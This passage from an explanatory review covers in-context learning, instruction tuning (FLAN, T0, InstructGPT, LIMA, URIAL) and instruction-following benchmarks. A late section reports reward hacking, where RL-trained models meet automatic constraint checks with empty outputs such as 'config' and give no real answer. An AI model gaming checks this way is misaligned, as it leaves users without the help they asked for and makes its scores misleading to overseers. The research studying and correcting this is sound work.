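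They also built a task that no model could have seen in training. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who wrote each one. All but one of the models did better than guessing. This is the best evidence that models can learn from demonstrations, because a model may well have a general idea of how writers differ, but it had to get these two people's habits from the prompt.

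But the models did not learn as an ordinary learning algorithm should. With flipped labels, they learned to give the flipped answer more often than chance, but they stayed much less certain than with correct labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Telling them that the labels were flipped helped only at first. When the labels switched from correct to flipped halfway through the prompt, or the other way round, the models favored whichever kind was nearer the question, even after equal numbers of both. In the Bayesian calculation above, order makes no difference, because multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same product.

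Kossen and colleagues therefore reject Wei and colleagues' claim that large models can override what they learned in training. The two papers' measurements conflict less than their wording does, since in both, capable models' predictions shift a long way toward the flipped labels but don't follow them completely.

Whether a model recognizes or learns may depend on how varied its training was. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, one of which was to predict the next ball drawn from an urn. Suppose training used only urns with 50% and 90% red balls, and the prompt shows draws from an urn with 70%. A predictor limited to the training urns would eventually settle on 50%, which fits the draws better than 90%, while one that counts the red balls drawn would get near 70%.

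Models trained on few urns acted like the predictor with a fixed list, and models trained on many acted like the one that counts. With an intermediate number of urns, models counted at first, then switched to the list with more training. Both strategies are Bayesian and differ only in which tasks they treat as possible beforehand, so evidence that a model learns new tasks refutes only the version of the Bayesian account with a short list. The text that large language models train on contains a huge variety of tasks, which ought to favor the more flexible strategy, though language is very different from urns.

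### Looking inside the model

A language model builds up its vector for each token over many layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied one type, the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose the name "Ines Okafor" appears early in a document and "Ines" comes up again later:

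1. An attention head in an earlier layer has added to each token's vector some information about the token before it. The vector for "Okafor" therefore records that "Ines" came just before.
2. At the second "Ines", the induction head looks for earlier tokens that came after "Ines", and finds "Okafor".
3. It raises the score of "Okafor" as the next token.

If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head generally makes B more likely when A appears again. This works even for random tokens, so the head isn't relying on memorized phrases.

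Olsson and colleagues proposed that such heads account for most in-context learning. They found that the heads appear early in training, just when models get much better at using earlier text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. The researchers also measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which isn't the same as accuracy on a task with demonstrations.

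Literal copying helps with some tasks and hurts on others. After "Sentiment:", it makes "positive" and "negative" more likely, the labels that followed the same word earlier. In the library problem with two demonstrations, it would make 29 and 58 more likely, the answers to the other problems.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found something closer to a representation of the task itself. They took prompts with demonstrations of, say, antonyms, and recorded the average output of each attention head. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, they kept the ten heads with the largest effect, averaged over many tasks, and added up those heads' average outputs for the antonym task to get the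 function vector for antonyms.

Adding a function vector to the model's internal state can replace the demonstrations. Across six simple tasks, including antonyms, capitals and past tenses, adding the vector raised accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten demonstrations. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. A single vector is far too small to hold a dictionary of antonyms, so it must trigger a procedure the model already has. For tasks like these, this strongly supports recognition.

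Hendel and colleagues (2023) independently found what they called task vectors. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that these vectors come from the model's whole internal state at one layer rather than from selected attention heads.

Researchers next asked which heads matter most. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), disabled the 1% or 3% of heads that best matched the induction pattern, and concluded that these heads are essential to few-shot learning in widely used models. Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), noticed that many heads score fairly high as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so disabling one kind partly disables the other. They separated the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million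 to 7 billion parameters.

Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy a lot. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the main function-vector heads reduced it little more than disabling heads at random. The difference grew with model size. However, induction heads usually mattered more on Olsson and colleagues' measure, and this difference in measures explains much of the disagreement.

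Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads early in training, so Yin and Steinhardt speculated that learning to copy helps a model develop them. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea by training a 1-billion-parameter model without rewarding it for any token that an induction head could have predicted. The model became much worse at repeating sequences. But on 34 tasks where the answer has to come from the model's own knowledge or processing, it scored 19.5%, against 20.6% for a normally trained model. When the researchers excluded demonstrations that contained the right answer, it scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. A model evidently doesn't need to become good at copying before it can do such tasks, though the scores are low and the main comparison used only one training run of each kind.

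In models with up to 34 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues found some heads that push the model toward the set of possible labels and others that help it choose the right one. Induction heads mostly overlapped with the first group. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that the set of labels matters even when the pairings are wrong. It may also explain why induction heads look more important in some papers than in others, since Yang and colleagues mainly tested classification, where the right label is usually in the prompt, while many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks call for a word that isn't there.

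In larger models, task information seems to be spread across more than a handful of attention heads. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 name things from their definitions. Accuracy rose from 75% with one demonstration to 88% with 24. Over the same range, representations in the model's middle and late layers became more alike across different sets of demonstrations, and interfering with these representations affected the answers.

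Function vectors do not work in every model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) obtained them in GPT-J and the small Gemma 2 by a different method. But *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that they failed to make Gemma 3 models do a task without demonstrations. All of this work uses models whose weights researchers can inspect, so it is unknown how far the findings apply to the strongest closed models.

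### What examples can reveal about an ability

Recognition better explains how models do tasks that are common in training text, such as judging sentiment, naming capitals or giving antonyms. It also fits the library problem, because two worked sums can't teach a model to multiply. When the answer depends on a private or arbitrary rule, like who wrote a message or how a bank separates two of its 77 categories of complaint, learning is the better explanation. Many prompts involve both, and larger models seem to make more use of the labels.

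Demonstrations are a fair way to elicit an ability when the model has already learned the task, because they meet Greenblatt and colleagues' condition that a reasonable prompt should not supply the capability itself. A tester should choose examples that rule out other readings of the task, as Sydney did, before adding more examples of the same kind. If the score stays low after that, the cause is less likely to be a misunderstanding of the task and more likely to be a missing ability.

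When the rule is new, a high score shows that the model can learn it from that many demonstrations. This ability is often useful, but it doesn't mean the model could do the task without them. Rerunning the test with unrelated labels can show whether the model can learn the pairing. Results with random labels are harder to interpret because, as Kossen and colleagues point out, a capable model might detect that the answers are random and give random answers too. Another useful check is to leave out demonstrations that share the test question's answer. In Şahin and colleagues' experiment, the normally trained model did worse without them, so it had apparently been copying some of its answers from the prompt.

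## Training models to follow instructions

Most users would rather ask for what they want than put demonstrations in every prompt. Instruction tuning is meant to make models follow such requests, even for tasks they weren't trained on.

### FLAN

Google researchers tested this in 2021 with a model called FLAN, short for Finetuned Language Net. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, built and tested it in five steps. (This is Jason Wei, not the Jerry Wei who flipped the labels in demonstrations.)

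1. They collected 62 public datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another.
2. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turn an example into an instruction. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a movie review instead of the sentiment of one.
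3. For classification tasks, they listed the possible answers at the end of the prompt. Otherwise a model might spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes" and seem to prefer "no".
4. They fine-tuned LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters, on a mixture of the datasets, with a randomly chosen template for each example. No dataset contributed more than 30,000 examples.
5. To test a cluster, they trained a separate copy of the model on the other clusters only.

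For the sentences "Ines took 23 books off the cart" and "The cart has fewer books than before", one template might ask whether the second sentence follows from the first, and another whether a reader can conclude the second from the first. The copy of the model tested on such questions had not been fine-tuned on any inference datasets, or on any paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are so similar. A good score therefore had to come from something more general than training on the task.

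FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 of them it also beat GPT-3 with demonstrations. It won by a large margin on ANLI, an inference test on which demonstrations had barely helped GPT-3. These counts use the template that scored best on a separate development set, so a user with an ordinary instruction would probably get somewhat worse results.

FLAN was much less successful on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph. It beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks, which test common sense or the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to. Wei and colleagues' explanation is that a base model already continues text, so an instruction to do so adds almost nothing.

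FLAN's improvement seems to depend on the instructions themselves, not just on training on many tasks. The researchers fine-tuned the same model without instructions in two ways. In one version, the input for a translation task was only the sentence, such as "The dog runs.", and the output was its French translation. In the other, the name of the task and dataset came before the sentence. Both versions did substantially worse than FLAN on new tasks. The comparison is a little unfair to the first version, which was tested with instructions but had not been trained on any. But the second version did worse than FLAN even when the test prompts used dataset names.

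Instruction tuning also works together with demonstrations. Using up to 16 demonstrations raised FLAN's scores on every task cluster tested and made them depend less on the choice of template. But instruction tuning made smaller models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, worse at new tasks.

### T0 and Flan-PaLM

A large collaboration organized around the company Hugging Face tried nearly the same idea on a much smaller model. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 and called the result T0. They also had 62 datasets and 12 types of task, but they left four types out of training and tested a single model on all four. They had 36 volunteers write the prompts and encouraged them to vary the style. In one prompt, the user poses as an administrator of the website Quora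 who wants to know whether to merge two questions.

T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from the excluded tasks, although GPT-3 is about 16 times as large. If anything, the scoring favored GPT-3, because T0's score was the median over all the prompts for a dataset, while GPT-3's came from one prompt. When Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten prompts for RTE, another inference test, its accuracy was roughly that of guessing on nine of them. Training T0 on more prompts per dataset generally raised its median score and narrowed the spread between prompts.

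T0 also had trouble with sentence completion. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, its median accuracy was 33.7% with instructions and 57.9% without them. So an instruction can keep a model from showing an ability it has, even if the model was trained to follow instructions.

Google then applied the method at a larger scale. *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) describes Flan-PaLM, which Hyung Won Chung and colleagues made by fine-tuning the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on more than 1,800 tasks. This took only 0.2% of the computation used in pretraining. Across four groups of benchmarks, scores on new tasks rose with both model size and the number of training tasks. Wei and Tay also report a 10% gain over plain PaLM, but that figure is for Flan-U-PaLM, which also had a short extra round of pretraining, so the gain isn't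 due to instruction tuning alone.

The Flan-PaLM training data mixed prompts with demonstrations, prompts without them, and examples with written reasoning. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) removed one component at a time and trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 on the rest. Without the reasoning examples, the model's average score on five chain-of-thought tests fell from 35.8 to 28.8 zero-shot and from 34.1 to 24.6 few-shot. A model can evidently lose some of its ability to reason in writing, or fail to develop it, if it is trained only on direct answers.

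The loss was even larger on BIG-Bench Hard with chain-of-thought prompts, where the score without demonstrations fell from 33.9 to 18.2. But removing the reversed tasks instead, which have no special connection to reasoning, lowered the same score to 15.7. The five chain-of-thought tests are therefore better evidence of what the reasoning examples contributed, though they too were run on a model far smaller than PaLM.

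### InstructGPT and human preferences

The datasets behind FLAN and T0 mostly have short answers that a program can check. But open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers, and classification and question answering only about 18%. A prompt like "Write a story about a wise frog" has no reference answer, so Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write example responses and judge the models' responses.

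The contractors first wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts from customers and contractors. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these responses. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to predict the next token of the written response.

For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the models. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. For one prompt, the reward model's training minimizes

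loss = −(2 / K(K − 1)) Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where the sum runs over the pairs, y_w is the response the contractor preferred and y_l is the other one. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in reward into a probability that the contractor prefers y_w.

Suppose a contractor prefers "47 books are left" to a response that just adds another worksheet problem. If the reward model assigns them rewards of 2 and 0, the predicted probability of that preference is 0.88 and the pair's loss is 0.13. If the rewards are swapped, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The probability and loss depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would change neither.

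In the last stage, the model wrote responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the weights to raise the score. A reward model is only an approximation of human judgment, and a model trained hard against it can find strange responses that it overrates. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model. Training maximizes the average of

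r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))

where π_RL is the model in training, π_SFT is the supervised model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To see the effect, let β be 0.1. A response with a reward of 3.0 that the new model makes 20 times as probable as the old one did has a penalty of 0.3 and nets 2.7. An odd response with a reward of 3.2 that has become 22,000 times as probable has a penalty of 1.0 and nets 2.2. The penalty makes the more ordinary response the better choice.

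This training made the model worse than GPT-3 on some standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI greatly reduced these declines by adding a term to the objective, γ times the average of log π_RL(x) over pretraining text. This term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well.

Contractors preferred the responses of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because the smaller model usually did what the prompt asked, which they cared about a great deal. Their preference doesn't mean the smaller model knew more or reasoned better, and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size.

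Prompting could close only part of this difference. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a prompt that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Contractors still preferred the large InstructGPT to GPT-3 with the better prompt 71% of the time. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models in 78% and 79% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on benchmark tasks evidently doesn't prepare a model very well for customers' open-ended requests.

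InstructGPT could also answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data, which was more than 96% English. GPT-3 could also do both but needed more careful prompting. This fits OpenAI's view that the training mostly brought out abilities the model already had.

### Does the training add ability or expose it?

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called that view the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use when responding to users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for this later training.

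"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. On 300 test prompts, people judged LIMA's response equal to or better than that of OpenAI's DaVinci003 in 65% of cases, and equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43%. Fine-tuning a smaller LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve its responses, as rated by ChatGPT.

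The paper's best evidence comes from longer conversations, where LIMA failed in 15 of 42 turns after training on 1,000 examples that each had only one question and one response. Adding 30 sample conversations to the training data reduced this to 1 of 46. Thirty conversations can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so they must have brought out an ability it had mostly learned already.

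Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined the effect of this training token by token. They had the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 write responses, then checked how the base model ranked each token in them. The base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens whose rank changed most were words like "However", "Thank" and "sorry", not the ones that carried facts.

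These percentages may overstate how similar the two models are in use. At every position, the base model predicted the next token from the text the chat model had written so far. When a base model writes on its own, the first few tokens can determine whether it solves the library problem or writes another one.

Lin and colleagues also dropped the fine-tuning altogether. Their method, URIAL, puts about 1,000 tokens of text before the user's request: a description of a helpful assistant and three carefully styled demonstrations. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the responses on a five-point scale. The base Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with this prompt, while its instruction-tuned version scored 4.44. For the smaller Llama 2, the tuned chat version scored higher than the prompted base model, 4.47 to 4.33. Lin and colleagues warn that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still need fine-tuning.

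URIAL's advantage mostly disappeared when Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested newer models on a different benchmark, MT-Bench. Each MT-Bench task has a request and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each response out of 10.

| Model | First request, URIAL | First request, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
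|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Prompted models do poorly on follow-ups partly because the prompt contains no conversations. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to the demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73. Adding more demonstrations stopped helping after 10 to 30.

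They also found that a good part of URIAL's success came from how the sampling program chose tokens. With no demonstrations, a base Mistral model scored 6.61 on first requests when the program always took the most probable token and discouraged repetition, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. This supports the view that base models can already follow instructions, since the model needed even less prompting than Lin and colleagues thought. But the content of the demonstrations mattered too. Swapping the answers among six demonstrations, so that each question had the answer to a different one, cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13. Min and colleagues' random labels lowered performance much less, probably because a wrong label still shows the right format, while a recipe in answer to a coding question doesn't.

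A more serious objection is that conversation was the wrong thing to measure. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA model answered 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems correctly, and the GSM8K model 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's responses to those same problems 84.4% of the time. Judges who reward a pleasant style can miss wrong answers, which weakens the evidence from both LIMA and URIAL.

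Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Their result shows that a few examples don't bring out everything. It leaves open whether the later examples taught the model new reasoning or made it more reliable at using reasoning it already had, because accuracy would rise either way.

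*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate the superficial part of alignment from the rest by training only the model's last layer, which turns the output of the earlier layers into scores for tokens. It counted whatever this could achieve as superficial. Training the last layer wasn't enough for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, so the paper concluded that alignment is only partly superficial.

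Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replied that nothing requires existing knowledge to be accessible from the last layer alone. They measure how much information someone has to add to the model:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or weight changes in compressed form. If a short program is enough for a high score, most of what the task requires must already be in the weights. With minimal prompts, the tested pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. That program is far too small to teach a model arithmetic and English, so the low scores were mostly failures of elicitation.

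The last part of the improvement was harder to get. A program of 151 kilobytes brought the same model to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, leveled off at 58.4% before post-training, with a program of about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, it reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. So post-training made good performance much easier to reach, and also raised the model's performance above anything the researchers could get from the pretrained weights.

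Some of that increase may be new learning, particularly as the post-training data included the GSM8K training set. But nobody can compute the true shortest program, so a better search might have got more from the pretrained model. The evidence supports the superficial hypothesis quite well for style, conversation and general knowledge, and less well for difficult skills. Fine-tuning a model on new facts may even be harmful. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites several papers in which doing so made the model hallucinate more.

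### Instruction training today

Developers still generally start with supervised fine-tuning on prompts and responses, though other models now write many of the examples. They then train on preferences between responses, either with a reward model, as in InstructGPT, or with methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on the preferred and rejected responses. Many add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether this last step adds reasoning ability.

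Supervised fine-tuning may need to teach less when reinforcement learning follows it. In experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found that fine-tuning that taught only the form of a response prepared the model well enough for reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The paper predicts that larger models will need even less of this preparation, but it didn't test any.

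## How reliably models follow instructions

An instruction can elicit an ability only if the model follows it. Suppose a tester asks a model to answer the library problem with only a number, and it writes "There are 47 books left on the cart." The arithmetic is right, but the model has broken the instruction. To test for such failures, researchers take ordinary requests and add constraints, which are rules about the form or content of the response. Current models usually follow a single familiar constraint. They do much worse with unusual constraints or several at once, and some have learned to satisfy a constraint while hardly answering the request.

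### Constraints that a program can check

The best-known test is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, drawn from a list of 25 types. A prompt might ask for 450 to 500 words, forbid commas, or require an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A short program can check each of these. IFEval leaves out constraints like "write with a funny tone", which two readers might judge differently.

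Even these checks can reject a correct response. If the model puts the last line of the email in bold, the formatting marks keep the program from finding the exact phrase. IFEval therefore has two scores. The strict score is based on the response as written. The loose score also counts versions without the formatting marks, the first line or the last line, and accepts the response if any version passes. Loose scoring keeps an opening like "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also pass a response that is slightly too long. GPT-4 met 83.6% of the constraints under strict scoring and 85.4% under loose scoring. Under strict scoring, it met every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts.

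IFEval soon became too easy. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Developers had also begun to train for it. Nemotron-4 340B, for instance, was trained on data generated from IFEval's list of constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced IFBench, which has 58 new constraints, such as making every Nth word French or keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

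Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's constraints. The difference in scores doesn't establish this, because they also chose the new constraints to be challenging. One of their training experiments is better evidence. They trained a model on constraints such as "at most N sentences" with values of N from 20 to 40, then tested it with values from 1 to 20. It did consistently worse than models whose training values included the test range. So a model may not fully apply what it has learned about a constraint even when only the numbers change.

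### Several constraints at once

If a model meets each constraint with probability q, and success on one has no bearing on success on another, then the probability of meeting all k of them is:

p(all k) = qᵏ

If a model meets each of ten constraints 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would break at least one in about 40% of its responses, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. To meet all ten 95% of the time, it would need to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

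*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) provides benchmark data to compare with this formula. It spreads one to three IFBench constraints over a conversation with 4 to 10 user turns and scores only the final response, which has to meet all the constraints. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 14 models, passing 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Every task is solvable, at least in the sense that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 met all its constraints within eight attempts. Several of the tested models already have successors, which may well score higher.

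On average, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Each extra constraint multiplied the pass rate by about 0.61, so the rate fell geometrically, as the formula predicts, but much more slowly than it would if passing each constraint were independent. Among the Claude and open-weight models, single-constraint pass rates ranged from 16.4% to 40.7%. Under independence, the rates at three constraints would range from less than 0.5% to 7%. All of these models instead kept about a third of their single-constraint rate, which works out to a range of about 5% to 14%.

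A response that meets one constraint is therefore more likely than usual to meet the others. This may be partly because tasks that a strong model failed eight times were discarded from the benchmark, which also removed combinations of constraints that clash. For compatible constraints, qᵏ probably somewhat underestimates the chance of meeting all k.

The other half of ComplexIF has more ordinary requirements, such as keeping a persona or writing for a certain audience. Language models judge most of these. The tested models met 90.6% of the individual requirements, compared with 37.5% of the checkable constraints. But tasks had 6.8 requirements on average, and the share of tasks on which a model met all of them ranged from 53.0% for Qwen3.5 4B to 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have had an advantage, because it wrote the tasks and the benchmark kept only those it had solved at least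 once. Switching judges changed a model's score by 7 points on average but hardly affected the ranking.

### Long conversations

Xu and colleagues found that conversation length had no effect between 4 and 10 turns, and that models obeyed constraints from the opening turn as often as recent ones. But accuracy fell over 50 turns in *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models, most of them open-weight, on constraints from real users' chats. Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last when the first turn contained a single constraint, and by 38% when it contained three. It fell by 63% when the constraints arrived one at a time, but that figure also reflects the increase from one constraint to three during the conversation.

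The best of the 11 models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single constraint but 40% when constraints accumulated. It ended below 60% in both settings with three constraints.

In another version of the test, users added or replaced constraints every few turns, so that every active constraint was at most 15 turns old. Accuracy still fell by 27%, so the decline can't be due only to the first turn no longer fitting in some models' context windows. Models seem to lose track of older instructions. They don't simply become worse at following instructions late in a conversation, because accuracy returned to its starting level when a new constraint replaced the old one.

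In ComplexIF, a strong model wrote the earlier responses in advance, whereas in SEQUOR each model continues from its own responses. A response that breaks a constraint stays in the prompt and may act as a demonstration of breaking it. This could explain some of the decline, though neither paper tests this explanation.

### The number and type of constraints

Each task in *LIFT* (October 2026) is to write a whole document, and most constraints apply only to particular sections. One section might have to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 784 such tasks. The scores below are the weighted percentage of constraints met. The percentage of documents with no mistakes would be much lower.

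| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90 | 72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88 | 65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 59 | 71 |

Adding constraints hurts weaker models much more than stronger ones. On short documents, going from the fewest constraints to the most lowered GPT-5.5's score from 97 to 93 and GPT-5 nano's from 71 to 47. GPT-5 nano also got worse at sections that had no more constraints than before, because of constraints elsewhere in the document. For a small model, the chance q of following each constraint therefore falls as the number of constraints k grows, so qᵏ with a fixed q can overestimate the chance of following them all.

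Strong models have more trouble with constraints that cover the whole document, even though tasks of this kind have far fewer constraints. The difference remained for nearly every model when Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer. Conflicting constraints may explain some of the difference, since the program that generates the tasks does not check all of a task's constraints against each other.

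The strongest models were close to perfect at keeping to the outline, counting emoji and covering the required content. Their scores varied most on tables, lists, code and capitalization. Kimi K3 scored 98 on code, for example, while three other leading models scored between 73 and 83. The scores for content, tables, lists and code are probably too high, because they come from a language model judge that accepted 45 of 78 responses that human raters had rejected.

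### Satisfying the constraint without answering the question

A program that counts commas or keywords does not measure the quality of a response. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. When asked for an explanation, the model wrote one that three language model judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the same request also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which met the constraint but was rated 2.00 for quality. In the paper's tests of leading models on IFBench, models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers.

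Training that rewards models for passing automatic checks of instruction following can make them satisfy more constraints but give worse answers. Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the data released with IFBench. On average, the share of constraints satisfied rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. One trained model, asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, answered only "config".

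Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had already satisfied the constraint before training. The constraint can't explain that drop, because the model's earlier answers met it and still scored higher. Some loss of quality is reasonable on other prompts, because the judges saw the request without the constraint, and a good answer under a strange constraint may look odd.

Goldstein and colleagues saw the same in Qwen2.5-7B. As the model trained on IFBench's training constraints, its median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and then to 18. A reward that also covered the required content prevented this.

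Yoon and colleagues propose a fix that needs no extra judge. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y, Bayes' rule gives:

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | x, y) · p(y | x)

The checker's reward reflects only the first factor, whether the response meets the constraint, and omits the second, how plausible the response is as an answer to the request alone. Simply rewarding high plausibility, p(y | x), also fails, because repetitive text is very predictable. In one small model, this reward more than tripled response length and halved quality. The proposed method instead gives a bonus only when the plausibility lies between the original model's values for its responses with and without the constraint. Responses above that range get no reward at all. With this method, constraint satisfaction rose to 34.64%, a smaller gain than with the checker alone, and quality stayed at 4.59.

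### Whether reasoning first helps

Reasoning before the response could help a model plan around the constraints and check a draft against them. In ComplexIF, turning reasoning on raised the pass rate from 16.0% to 28.0% for Qwen3.5 9B and from 22.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.5 27B. GPT-OSS 120B went from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high. With reasoning off, going from 4 to 27 billion parameters raised Qwen3.5's pass rate by only about 7 points. With reasoning on, the Qwen models wrote 5,300 to 6,100 tokens per response instead of about 700.

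Yoon and colleagues found a similar difference in models without additional training on AdvancedIF, a test with requirements written by experts. Qwen3-4B met all the requirements in 30.9% of responses without reasoning and 41.1% with it. In both papers, the runs with reasoning also used different sampling settings, which may explain part of the difference.

These gains apply to models that keep their reasoning separate from the final response. If a user asks an ordinary model to think step by step, the reasoning becomes part of the response and can easily break a word limit or a ban on commas.

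A user can also ask for the answer first, then ask the model to revise it to meet the constraint. After training on IFBench's data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met 71.7% of IFBench's constraints this way, compared with 45.9% when the task and constraints came in one prompt. But the version that Pyatkin and colleagues trained directly from the base model did slightly worse with revision, so a tester would have to try both methods.

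### What this means for measuring an ability

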